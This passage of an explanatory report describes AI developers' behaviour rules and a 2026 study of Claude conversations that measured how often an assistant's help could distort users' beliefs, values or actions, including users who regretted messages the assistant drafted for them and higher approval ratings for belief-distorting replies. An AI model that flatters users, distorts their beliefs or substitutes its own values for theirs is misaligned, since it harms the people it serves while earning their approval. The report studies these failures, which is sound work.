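OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a formal framework for how models follow instructions, resolve conflicts and respect users' freedom. Elsewhere, OpenAI says that users and developers can override most of the Spec's guidelines within limits OpenAI sets, and that models should "empower users to make their own best decisions" without steering them towards an agenda. The February 2025 version, which *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026) quotes, lets the assistant "politely push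 back" when a request goes against the user's best interests.

*SIGMA* (2026), a research paper on training models from such documents, includes a similar rule that the model should point out risks the person may not have considered and then respect their choice, because that person has to live with the consequences. Under all these rules, the model should generally inform people and then obey them, at least where the choice mainly affects the person making it. The rules describe how developers want their models to behave, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

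### Approval and regret in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which an assistant's help might have worked against the user. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team used language models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025, for three kinds of "disempowerment potential". An exchange might distort the user's beliefs, lead the user to adopt the assistant's value judgements, or lead the user to hand over decisions that should express their own values.

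Severe cases were rare. Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, and the other two kinds each appeared in 0.01 to 0.1 percent. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential harm had actually occurred. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent, but none of distorted value judgements. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many soon regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These people had got what they asked for, so their regret is direct evidence that doing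 what people ask can harm them by their own standards.

People with distorted beliefs, by contrast, mostly went on believing them. A machine that reconsidered only after people expressed regret would miss these cases, along with people who regretted a message but never came back to say so. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figures for actual harm are probably too low. They also caution that their classifiers make errors and that they analyzed each conversation separately.

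To measure users' approval, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that people had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those with signs that the user had actually adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average for interactions with signs of distorted actions or value judgements, partly because the researchers had used expressions of regret to help identify those cases.

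The ratings show that approval at the time is poor evidence of what someone will stand by later. They don't show that people prefer to be disempowered, because only some users leave ratings and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common such replies were.

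They don't conclude that assistants should overrule people, because they think an assistant that substitutes its own values for the user's also risks disempowering the user, and that people can reasonably choose to defer to others. When someone asks what to say to a partner, an assistant could first ask what they want the message to express, then help write it. They make an exception for people in acute crisis, whose immediate safety should come first.
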